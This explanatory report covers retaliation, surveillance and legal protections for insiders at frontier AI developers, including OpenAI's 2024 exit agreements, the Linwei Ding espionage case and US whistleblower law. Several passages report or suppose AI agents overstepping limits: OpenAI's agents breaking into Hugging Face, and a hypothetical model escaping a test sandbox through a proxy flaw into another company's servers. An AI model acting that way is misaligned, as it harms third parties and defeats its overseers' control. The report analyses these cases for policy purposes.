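# Pressure on the people who build advanced AI: retaliation, surveillance, coercion and the protections against them

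## Who comes under pressure, from whom, and how

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of their staff know things about those models that regulators, competitors and the public do not. Their employer may want them to keep quiet. A foreign government may want what they know, and the government of the country they live in may want their testimony or want to keep them from leaving. The pressure each party can apply depends on contracts, trade-secret law, whistleblower statutes and immigration rules.

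An insider is any current or former employee, contractor or adviser with non-public knowledge of a developer's systems or conduct. Insiders can come under pressure even if they have done nothing with that knowledge.

### What insiders know

A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training. RAND, a US research organisation, called the weights the crown jewels of an AI company in a 2024 report on protecting them, because a thief gets the product of the whole investment in data, algorithms and computing power.

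Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep its weights on secured servers, but knowledge about training is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Experts at the workshop behind the study said that some ideas are small enough to escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, including ideas as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on. A stolen weight file gives the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Rivals and foreign intelligence services therefore have reason to take an interest in the people who know these methods, as well as in the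 servers that hold the weights.

Internal test results and incident records are probably worth less to a competitor and more to the public. Test results show what a model did when the developer's staff tried, for example, to make it help with a cyberattack, and they can cover unreleased models. Incident records show what went wrong in use. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, examine internal records of the hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

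Regulators often have little information about companies' AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that to show a law covers a system, an agency needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it, but the agency cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, partly solves this problem by making large developers register. Trade-secret protection is another barrier, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as the most important reason to take whistleblowing in AI seriously. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar argument in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that without effective government oversight,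 insiders are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a 2025 Financial Times report, describes "information tenting" at OpenAI, under which staff could see only the projects they were cleared for, and people working on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who were also cleared. Tenting protects secrets, but it also shortens the list of suspects after a leak, because fewer people had access to the leaked material. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reports that OpenAI built a tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI drew on public accounts and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

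### Silence or access

Someone who puts pressure on an insider wants the insider either to say nothing, or to hand something over or stay within reach.

Employers mostly want silence. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad secrecy and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity (shares or share-like rights they had already earned). The terms would have indefinitely barred them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

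Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how Meta enforced an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private tribunal, to stop its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her book about the company. Companies can also put pressure on outsiders who help insiders. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign for published whistleblowing policies.

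A foreign state more often wants access, and it may begin with an offer. China's talent plans, for example, use government funding to draw skilled people to the country. A state that already has the expert on its territory may only want to keep the knowledge there. It can do that with an exit ban, an order that stops a person from leaving the country.

In the table, "own state" means the government under whose law the person lives and works, and "foreign state" means any other government. For an engineer who lives abroad, the "foreign state" may be the one where they hold citizenship and have parents.

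| Who presses | Means | Usual aim | What it can cost the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Money: cancelling vested equity or blocking its sale | Silence | Wealth already earned; nearly $2 million at stake for Kokotajlo |
| Employer | Contract: confidentiality agreement, non-disparagement clause, compulsory arbitration | Silence | Freedom to criticise, sometimes even from public facts |
| Employer | Dismissal | Silence, and a warning to colleagues | Salary, future payouts, references |
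| Employer | Lawsuit, or the threat of one | Silence, or the return of documents | Legal fees; disclosure of private messages to the other side |
| Employer | Surveillance: access logs, searches of work accounts | Finding a source | Anonymity, and the trust of colleagues |
| Foreign state | Money: a post, a grant, backing for a start-up | Access | Dependence on the payer; prosecution in the country of work |
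| Foreign state | Surveillance: intrusion into phones and accounts | Access, or material for later threats | Privacy, including that of contacts |
| Foreign state | Family: threats or favours to relatives on its territory | Access or silence | Relatives' safety or livelihood |
| Foreign state | Travel: an exit ban during a visit | Keeping the person within reach | The job abroad; separation from a household there |
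| Own state | Immigration status: refusing or revoking a visa | Cooperation, silence or removal | Job and home together |
| Own state | Surveillance and legal orders for records | Evidence | Privacy; the names of people who spoke in confidence |
| Own state | Travel: questioning at the border, an exit ban | Information, or keeping the person within reach | Work and family life abroad |
| Own state | Prosecution | Punishment and deterrence | Prison, fines, legal fees, future employment |

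Different kinds of pressure also combine. Dismissing an engineer on a work visa can put the visa at risk, even if the employer never mentions immigration.

### Whistleblower, leaker, spy

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Companies sometimes dispute the label and call the person a disgruntled employee, as Transformer notes, but a report can be true even if the person making it holds a grudge. Whistleblowers are not always legally protected. A protected disclosure is a report that meets a particular law's conditions on who speaks, about what and to whom, which makes it unlawful to punish the person for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, although private companies build most of the models.

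A leaker gives non-public information to outsiders, often journalists, without permission and for any reason. US officials use the term more narrowly. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a government training body that defines leaks as "deliberate disclosures of classified information to the media". Most of what a private developer keeps secret is not classified, so a "leak" from an AI company is more likely to be a breach of contract, and perhaps a theft of trade secrets, than a leak in the official sense.

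A spy obtains secrets for a foreign state. A thief may take the same files for profit, and US law distinguishes the two by intent. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen and requires that the person knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that an espionage conviction can depend on that element. He copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while he was dealing with one Chinese technology company and founding another, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge overturned only the espionage convictions,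 according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's reasoning that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The prosecution had pointed to his application to a Chinese talent plan, but he filed it in late 2023, after that period.

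Even without the espionage counts, Ding was sentenced to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

Security staff use the term "insider threat" across all of these categories, for harm that someone with authorised access may do. The official US definition that Pistillo and colleagues cite includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers both a spy and an employee who attaches the wrong file.

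Suppose an engineer at an AI developer writes to an acquaintance: "The new model helped with the network attack in 9 of 40 test runs. Launch is still on for Thursday. Test sheet attached." The acquaintance advises a regulator, writes a widely read newsletter, and is paid by an institute abroad that a foreign ministry funds.

The engineer's lawyer will call her a whistleblower, because she told an adviser to the regulator about a danger before the launch. The company's lawyer will call her a leaker, because she sent an unpublished result to a newsletter writer in breach of her confidentiality agreement. A prosecutor who learns about the ministry may ask whether she is a spy. The security team can record an insider incident without choosing among these accounts, because someone with authorised access sent an internal file to an outside address.

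The message alone is not enough to judge which description is fair. It also matters whether she knew who funded the institute, whether she had first gone to her manager or the board, in which of his roles she was addressing the acquaintance, and what she attached. Saunders, who left OpenAI and signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes confidential information from trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He counts anything non-public about a company as confidential, and describes trade secrets as knowledge of how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them. By his definitions, "9 of 40" is confidential but not a trade secret, while a sheet that explains how the company built the model could well be one. Without the attachment, there would have been less reason to suspect her of spying, but the complaint about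 a leak would still have stood.

### Alleged, admitted, found by a court

A claim is *alleged* when one side makes it and the other has not conceded it. Three former employees allege that OpenAI fired them in October 2026 on a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one. The company's answer that they mishandled sensitive information is also an allegation. A criminal charge is an allegation too until a court rules on it or the defendant pleads guilty. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that an OpenAI employee was charged with intercepting conversations after the company found a hidden recording device, and that charge is still an allegation.

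A claim is *admitted* when the party it embarrasses concedes it. OpenAI apologised for its 2024 exit terms and promised not to enforce them, so their existence is not in dispute. The admission does not cover who knew about the terms. OpenAI's chief executive claimed he did not know about them, and Saunders accuses him of trying to minimise the problem.

A *finding by a court* is the strongest of these, but later rulings can change it, and it covers only what the court decided. The Department of Justice's January 2026 announcement presents Ding as guilty of economic espionage, which is no longer correct because the judge has since ruled that the evidence of intent fell short. That ruling does not establish that Ding had no such intent. He is also appealing what remains of the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

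### The cases that nobody hears about

Many disputes never reach any of these stages. An employee who signs a non-disparagement clause and keeps the shares does not make the news, and a confidential settlement usually produces no admission or finding. Even people who speak out often hide their names. Five of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter still worked at one of the companies, and four of those five signed anonymously.

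The best-known whistleblower cases are not representative. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers across many industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered harm to their careers. The lower figures count every unknown as a no, and the upper figures count every unknown as a yes. Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only successful reports and leans towards famous ones. Only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, which they attribute mainly to the sampling.

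The retaliation figure could be too high or too low. If a company punished 20 of 100 employees who reported a danger, and half of those 20 went public along with 4 of the other 80, then 10 of the 14 public cases would involve retaliation. That is a rate of 71 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. If the company instead punished 60 and paid 50 of them to keep quiet, and the other 10 went public along with 10 unpunished employees, the rate among public cases would be 50 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent.

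AIWI's collection has a similar problem. It identified more than 70 cases and had published 22 by March 2026. All six in which the whistleblower's name is known had some effect on the company, but that may reflect how cases become known more than how often speaking up works. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked with many whistleblowers and found that they usually came to the press only after official channels had failed them, so collections of cases will also rarely include managers who listen and fix the problem.

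## Checking what an employee has signed

Employees of an AI developer sign papers when they join, when they receive equity and when they leave. The papers refer to one another, so a line that employees overlook when they join can later determine what they lose if they refuse to sign the exit papers.

### The offer letter and the confidentiality agreement

An offer letter usually makes the job conditional on a confidentiality agreement, a contract that forbids revealing the company's non-public information. How much it forbids depends on how it defines "confidential". A narrow definition might cover model weights, source code and customer data, while a broad one covers everything the company has not published, including a manager's decision to cut a safety test short. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders told TIME that broadly worded confidentiality agreements at the leading developers made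 it risky for staff to voice concerns in public, even without a non-disparagement clause.

If an employee breaches a confidentiality agreement, the company can dismiss them, ask a court to forbid further disclosures and sue for damages. The duty of confidentiality continues after the employee leaves. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement but remained under a confidentiality agreement, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Exodus* (2024).

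US federal law protects some disclosures even when these contracts forbid them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets, and its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. According to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, a company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report. The rule makes an exception for information tied to the legal representation of a client, so a company's lawyers have less freedom to report than its engineers.

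The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. It protects only conversations with SEC staff about securities law, so it does not cover an employee who talks to another agency or a newspaper. An employee could plausibly report a developer to the SEC for deceiving investors if it told them that a model had passed a safety test it had failed. The rule would not help an employee report the release of a dangerous model if the developer had misled no investor.

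The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows disclosure to more recipients. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal, which the public cannot read. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. These protections apply whether or not the company is publicly traded.

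The immunity concerns trade-secret law, and the Act does not mention claims for breach of contract. It also does not excuse breaking into systems to get the material. The phrase "suspected violation of law" leaves out dangers that no law yet forbids. This was a central complaint in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which said that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

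| Who receives the information | Rule 21F-17 | Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff | Yes, on possible securities violations | Yes, in confidence, on a suspected violation of law |
| Another US federal, state or local official | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The person's own lawyer | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A US court | No | Yes, under seal |
| A journalist, or an outside evaluator such as METR | No | No |
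| A regulator in another country | No | No |

A "no" in the table means only that this particular law does not help.

The Act also requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that does, so employees can check theirs for this notice. An employee who never received it still has the immunity, and the employer cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from them under the Act. It is also worth checking for any requirement to ask the company's permission before talking to a government agency, and for any reference to a document that did not come with the offer, such as the equity plan.

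### The equity plan

Companies usually grant equity in portions that vest over several years. Employees normally lose the unvested part when they leave. What happens to the vested part depends on the plan, but even more on whether the shares trade.

At a listed company such as Google or Meta, a former employee can sell vested shares on the stock market. At a private company, the shares may have no buyer until the company arranges a tender offer, in which current and former staff may sell some of their shares. If the company also chooses who takes part, it controls whether a former employee can sell.

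An equity plan may let the company cancel vested equity, exclude its owner from sales, or buy the equity back at a price the company sets. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a commentary on documents that the news site Vox obtained, describes all three powers at OpenAI. The company could buy equity back at "fair market value", and Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's official figure for that value was $0.

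Excluding someone from share sales is harder to challenge than cancelling their shares, because the person still owns everything they earned and the company can truthfully say it has never taken anyone's vested equity. Exclusion also doesn't require a clause restricting speech. A former employee who knows the company will decide again next year who can sell has a reason to avoid criticizing it until then, whatever they signed. Mowshowitz wrote that in their place he would sell everything at the next opportunity.

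Neither Rule 21F-17 nor the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives anyone a right to take part in a share sale. The SEC could act if a company excluded someone from a sale for reporting a securities violation, but it would have to show that the report was the reason.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

A departing employee may receive a separation agreement. It commonly contains a release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the company, and it may also contain a non-disparagement clause. Many companies pay severance in return, but OpenAI offered departing staff the equity they had already earned.

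Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024. In the passage that Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, and that people could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign or if they signed and later violated its lifelong ban on criticism. The secrecy clause helps explain why the arrangement stayed hidden for years, because the people who knew the terms best had promised not to mention them.

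Under the papers OpenAI employees signed on joining, anyone who left had sixty days to sign a general release or lose their vested "units", OpenAI's name for its share-like rights. The exit papers set a deadline of seven days. When one former employee asked for more time to consult a lawyer, a company representative resisted, though OpenAI did give extensions to people who insisted. A lawyer who drafts such agreements for employers contacted Mowshowitz to defend most of OpenAI's approach as standard practice, but thought seven days indefensible and did not accept that a "release of claims" could fairly become a lifelong ban on criticism.

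After one former employee took legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024 and signed to keep the right to sell his equity. When people asked him publicly why he had left, he answered "no comment". Kokotajlo left in April and refused to sign. He put at risk roughly $2 million in equity, which he estimated was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. His refusal also left him free to tell others that the clause existed.

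### What OpenAI took back

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the Vox report and wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the terms. Vox then published documents which, as Gizmodo summarised them, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers tying equity to these terms. Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents, dated April 2023, of the company that handled the equity. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, but it makes his claim harder to accept. OpenAI said it had spotted the problem in February, but its chief operating officer was still signing exit papers with the old terms on 29 April.

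On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any of their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also said in the memo that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the clauses against recruiting its staff, and that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers.

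Reports differ on whom OpenAI released from non-disparagement clauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees but excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In August a spokesperson said that OpenAI had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The spokesperson may have been speaking loosely, or OpenAI may have extended the release. Someone with a mutual agreement would want OpenAI to confirm in writing whether the release covers them.

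Mowshowitz doubted that the memo bound OpenAI, because nobody had signed a new contract and the former employees had given nothing in exchange. He is not a lawyer, and a court might well hold a company to a written promise that people had relied on. His stronger point is that OpenAI had promised only not to cancel units, so it could still stop their owners from selling in tender offers. When asked about this, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, which leaves open what happens to those who refuse to sign or who criticise the company.

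Saunders was in this position when he spoke to TIME in June. OpenAI had told him that it did not intend to enforce his agreement, but he still believed that he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". His case suggests that the reversal made it possible for him to criticize the company publicly, though he still did not feel safe doing so.

### The four demands of the "Right to Warn" letter

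Kokotajlo and Saunders both signed the open letter of June 2024, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to the following:

1. No agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, no enforcement of existing ones, and no retaliation for such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
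3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand in May. But the word "hindering" covers more than the company's promise, because excluding a critic from a share sale hinders a benefit without cancelling it.

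The fourth demand asks companies to give up part of the confidentiality agreement. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other to keep confidences, and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". This is a serious objection to the fourth demand, since a team may record its doubts less frankly if any member can publish them. It is a weak objection to the first, because criticism based on public facts discloses nothing confidential. OpenAI agreed in general terms that rigorous debate was crucial and declined to comment further to TIME.

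### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers, who had already filed a formal complaint, wrote to the SEC's chair, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to waive the payments the SEC makes to successful whistleblowers. They also called for a federal investigation, as Luskin (2024) reported in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

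OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protects the right to raise issues with any government agency. In a letter of 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for proof: the updated agreements, the number of SEC investigations since 2023, and a record of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. That record bears directly on the alleged consent rule. His staff had already asked for the agreements twice in July, but OpenAI had not supplied them by the time of the letter.

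The SEC's earlier cases suggest how it would read papers like those in the complaint. In September 2023 it charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, over separation agreements in which certain departing employees gave up their right to whistleblower awards. The agreements also said that nothing limited employees' right to file a claim with a government agency, language that Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company the SEC Is Not Your Problem? Think Again* describes as seemingly standard. The SEC (2023) still found that removing the financial reward impeded reporting. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings, a penalty reduced because the company had since written to the former employees.

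The SEC has continued enforcement under the current administration. In May 2026 it settled with the retailer Foot Locker over a similar waiver, which about 148 departing employees had signed in return for severance. *SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports a penalty of $148,000, or roughly $1,000 for each person who signed. J.P. Morgan paid far more in a 2024 case, $18 million, but a penalty the size of Foot Locker's would matter little to a developer with billions in revenue.

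The law is also not fully settled, despite a run of successful cases. The law firm Troutman (2026) observes that the SEC has settled all its cases of this kind, so no court has decided whether the contested wording keeps people from reporting. Some lawyers argue that the SEC exceeded its authority in making the rule. National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17* cites one New York federal court that rejected a version of this argument, but that ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

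A company cannot lawfully use an exit agreement to obstruct a report to the SEC about securities violations. But the SEC's rule does not stop a company from paying employees to accept clauses that bar them from talking to newspapers or the public. Bills that would void such clauses for AI staff will help only if they become law.

### Terms in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 OpenAI papers show what to search for, but they do not establish what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI now ask people to sign when they join or leave.

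OpenAI has publicly committed to keeping non-disparagement clauses out of its standard exit papers and to not taking away vested equity. Those commitments do not cover individually negotiated settlements or specify who may sell in a tender offer, the details of which OpenAI kept secret in 2024. A departing employee needs either the current equity plan and the terms of the latest sale, or a written answer from the company on whether they can sell on the same terms as everyone else if they sign nothing and criticise OpenAI.

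OpenAI's promises don't bind other developers. The employer-side lawyer who wrote to Mowshowitz would have been surprised if Anthropic didn't use non-disparagement clauses too, but that was a guess from general practice, not evidence about Anthropic's contracts. At any of these companies, a hiring contract without such a clause doesn't rule one out, because OpenAI's clause came with the exit papers. Google DeepMind and Meta staff who hold listed shares can sell what has vested without waiting for a tender offer. Their unvested shares are still a reason to keep the job, and a severance offer can still include a clause restricting what they say.

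Secrecy clauses make it hard to learn about contract terms from former colleagues. As a partial remedy, readers of Mowshowitz's post suggested that people publish a dated statement that they have signed no contract whose existence they must keep secret, and take it down if that stops being true. Civil-liberties groups call this a warrant canary, and internet companies that may receive secret government orders use it. It is untested against a private contract, and a company could argue that removing the statement breaks the secrecy clause.

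### What three clauses would cost one engineer

Suppose an engineer at a private developer earns $300,000 a year. She holds 20,000 vested units, worth $2 million at the last sale price of $100 each, and 8,000 unvested units worth $800,000. The next tender offer is five months away, and each participant may sell a quarter of their vested units. These figures are invented and exclude taxes.

If she resigns, she loses the salary and the $800,000 whatever she signs. The clauses affect what remains.

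| Clause in the exit papers | If she refuses to sign |
|---|---|
| Three months' salary in return for a promise not to criticise | She forgoes $75,000 that she had not earned |
| Sign the same promise or lose all vested units | She loses $2 million that she had earned |
| Sign the same promise or stay out of tender offers | She keeps units worth $2 million on paper and cannot raise $500,000 from the next sale |

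The severance clause offers the employee money for her silence, and she can refuse it without losing anything she had when she resigned. Refusing under the cancellation clause costs her almost seven years' salary. Even signing doesn't remove the risk if the company can still cancel her units when she criticises it years later.

Her loss under the sale clause depends on the market. If the price falls to $60 before she can sell, her holding loses $800,000 in value. If it rises to $150, she gains $1 million on paper but still cannot use the money to pay a lawyer. A promise like the one OpenAI made in May 2024, never to cancel vested units, would protect her from the cancellation clause but not from the sale clause.

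## Finding out whether the law protects a report

An employee's contract sets out what the company could claim against them for talking, but whistleblower statutes determine whether it may also dismiss them for a particular report. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies, so by default no federal law protects their employees from retaliation for reporting, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Laws for particular industries, subjects and states fill some of the gaps, so an engineer can have two protections for one report and none for another.

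### Four questions

1. Does the law cover this person? Some laws protect only employees, and one protects only employees with a certain kind of job. Others include contractors, former staff or job applicants.
2. Does it cover this subject? It may cover any breach of law, only breaches of securities law, or also dangers that no law forbids.
3. Does it cover this recipient? A report to a manager, a regulator, a member of Congress and a journalist can have four different legal results.
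4. How sure must the person be? Few laws demand proof, but all demand more than a rumour.

A report has to pass all four tests under the same law, so an employee cannot rely on one statute to cover the report's subject and another to cover its recipient.

On the fourth question, the law usually requires a reasonable belief. The person must actually believe what they report, and it must be something that a person with the same training and information could reasonably believe. They can keep the protection even if they turn out to be wrong.

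The state where the person works also matters, because its employment law generally applies even if the company is headquartered elsewhere. Dates matter too, since several of the laws below are new.

Suppose an engineer at a private developer in San Francisco builds the sealed environments where the company tests unreleased models. She finds that a model given a hacking task could escape through a flaw in the network proxy and get into another company's servers. She estimates the likely losses at $40 million and does not expect anyone to be hurt. Her manager declines to postpone the test, so she writes to a government agency.

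OpenAI's agents did something like this to Hugging Face in July 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government.

### Dangers that no law forbids

Most private-sector employees in the US work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law prohibits. Whistleblower statutes make exceptions for some reports. The standard justification, according to LawAI, is that the public's interest in enforcing its laws outweighs some interference with freedom of contract. That argument is strongest when the employer has broken a law, and most statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct. A court can also compare a report with a statute more easily than it can decide whether a new technology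 is too dangerous.

Bullock and Arnold describe a case that falls outside such statutes. A developer's routine safety evaluation shows that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until one happens it is highly uncertain that the company has done anything illegal, and doubtful that an employee fired for telling an agency in confidence would have any legal recourse.

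Congress has gone further for some industries by passing whistleblower laws specific to them, but it has passed none for AI. The law protects railway workers who report hazardous safety or security conditions, and *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining among the industries with such laws.

State courts provide a weaker fallback. In 44 states, according to Wilson and colleagues, an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that offends public policy. But courts have required whistleblowers who report a public danger to identify a specific statute that the employer violated, so the original problem remains.

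A legislature can protect more reports of dangerous conduct without changing whistleblower law. If it requires developers to take a safety measure, failing to take it becomes illegal, and existing whistleblower statutes then protect people who report the failure. California has done this to some extent.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and of the subsidiaries in those companies' consolidated accounts. It therefore covers Google DeepMind's US staff and Meta's employees. It covers a private developer's staff only once the company goes public, although the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act can also cover employees of a listed company's private contractors.

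The report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, fraud against shareholders, or a violation of an SEC rule, and the employee must reasonably believe that such a violation occurred. The employee may report to a supervisor, to someone in the company with authority to investigate, to a federal agency or to Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says only that staff of listed companies with AI products "may be protected" under the Act. That caution is justified because a safety concern often has nothing to do with fraud.

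The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to private companies too, but it protects reports to fewer recipients. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, and it ruled against a man who had reported suspected securities violations only to his managers. An employee who tells a manager first and waits to see the reaction before going to the SEC has no Dodd-Frank protection in the meantime.

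As with Rule 21F-17, a safety problem counts only if the company misled investors about it. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that never made safety promises could therefore build a very risky model, and its employees would have nothing they could safely report.

The engineer in San Francisco cannot use Sarbanes-Oxley, because her employer is private. Dodd-Frank would help her if, for example, the company had told investors in its last funding round that it tested dangerous models in isolation, and she reported to the SEC that this was untrue. Without a statement like that, her warning is only about computer security, which Dodd-Frank does not cover.

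### California's two statutes

Most people who work on frontier models in the US work in California. LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code their most important whistleblower protection. The section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They may report this information to any government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies whether or not such reporting is part of their job.

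The section has two limits that AI staff could miss. It protects employees but not independent contractors, and it lets employers act against employees who violate trade secret confidentiality. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity does not expressly forbid an employer from firing someone who relies on it. A report that describes the danger without describing how the model works avoids the argument that it violated trade secret confidentiality.

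The engineer's main difficulty is that she needs a violation to report. US computer-crime law generally requires intentional unauthorised access, and a company that runs a careless test may not intend any. Nobody has broken into anything when she gives her warning, though the warning makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance later.

The second statute, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Someone on the evaluation or containment team has a good claim to be covered. A salesperson who hears about the same danger in a meeting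 is probably not covered, and neither is a contractor. According to LawAI, an earlier version of the bill would have protected contractors.

SB 53 protects two kinds of report. One concerns a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

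- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that this list leaves out serious dangers, such as a model that gives extremely effective guidance on making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI was analysing the earlier bill, which set the threshold at more than 100 people, but the objection also applies to the enacted law, because its list omits conventional explosives even if they could kill hundreds.

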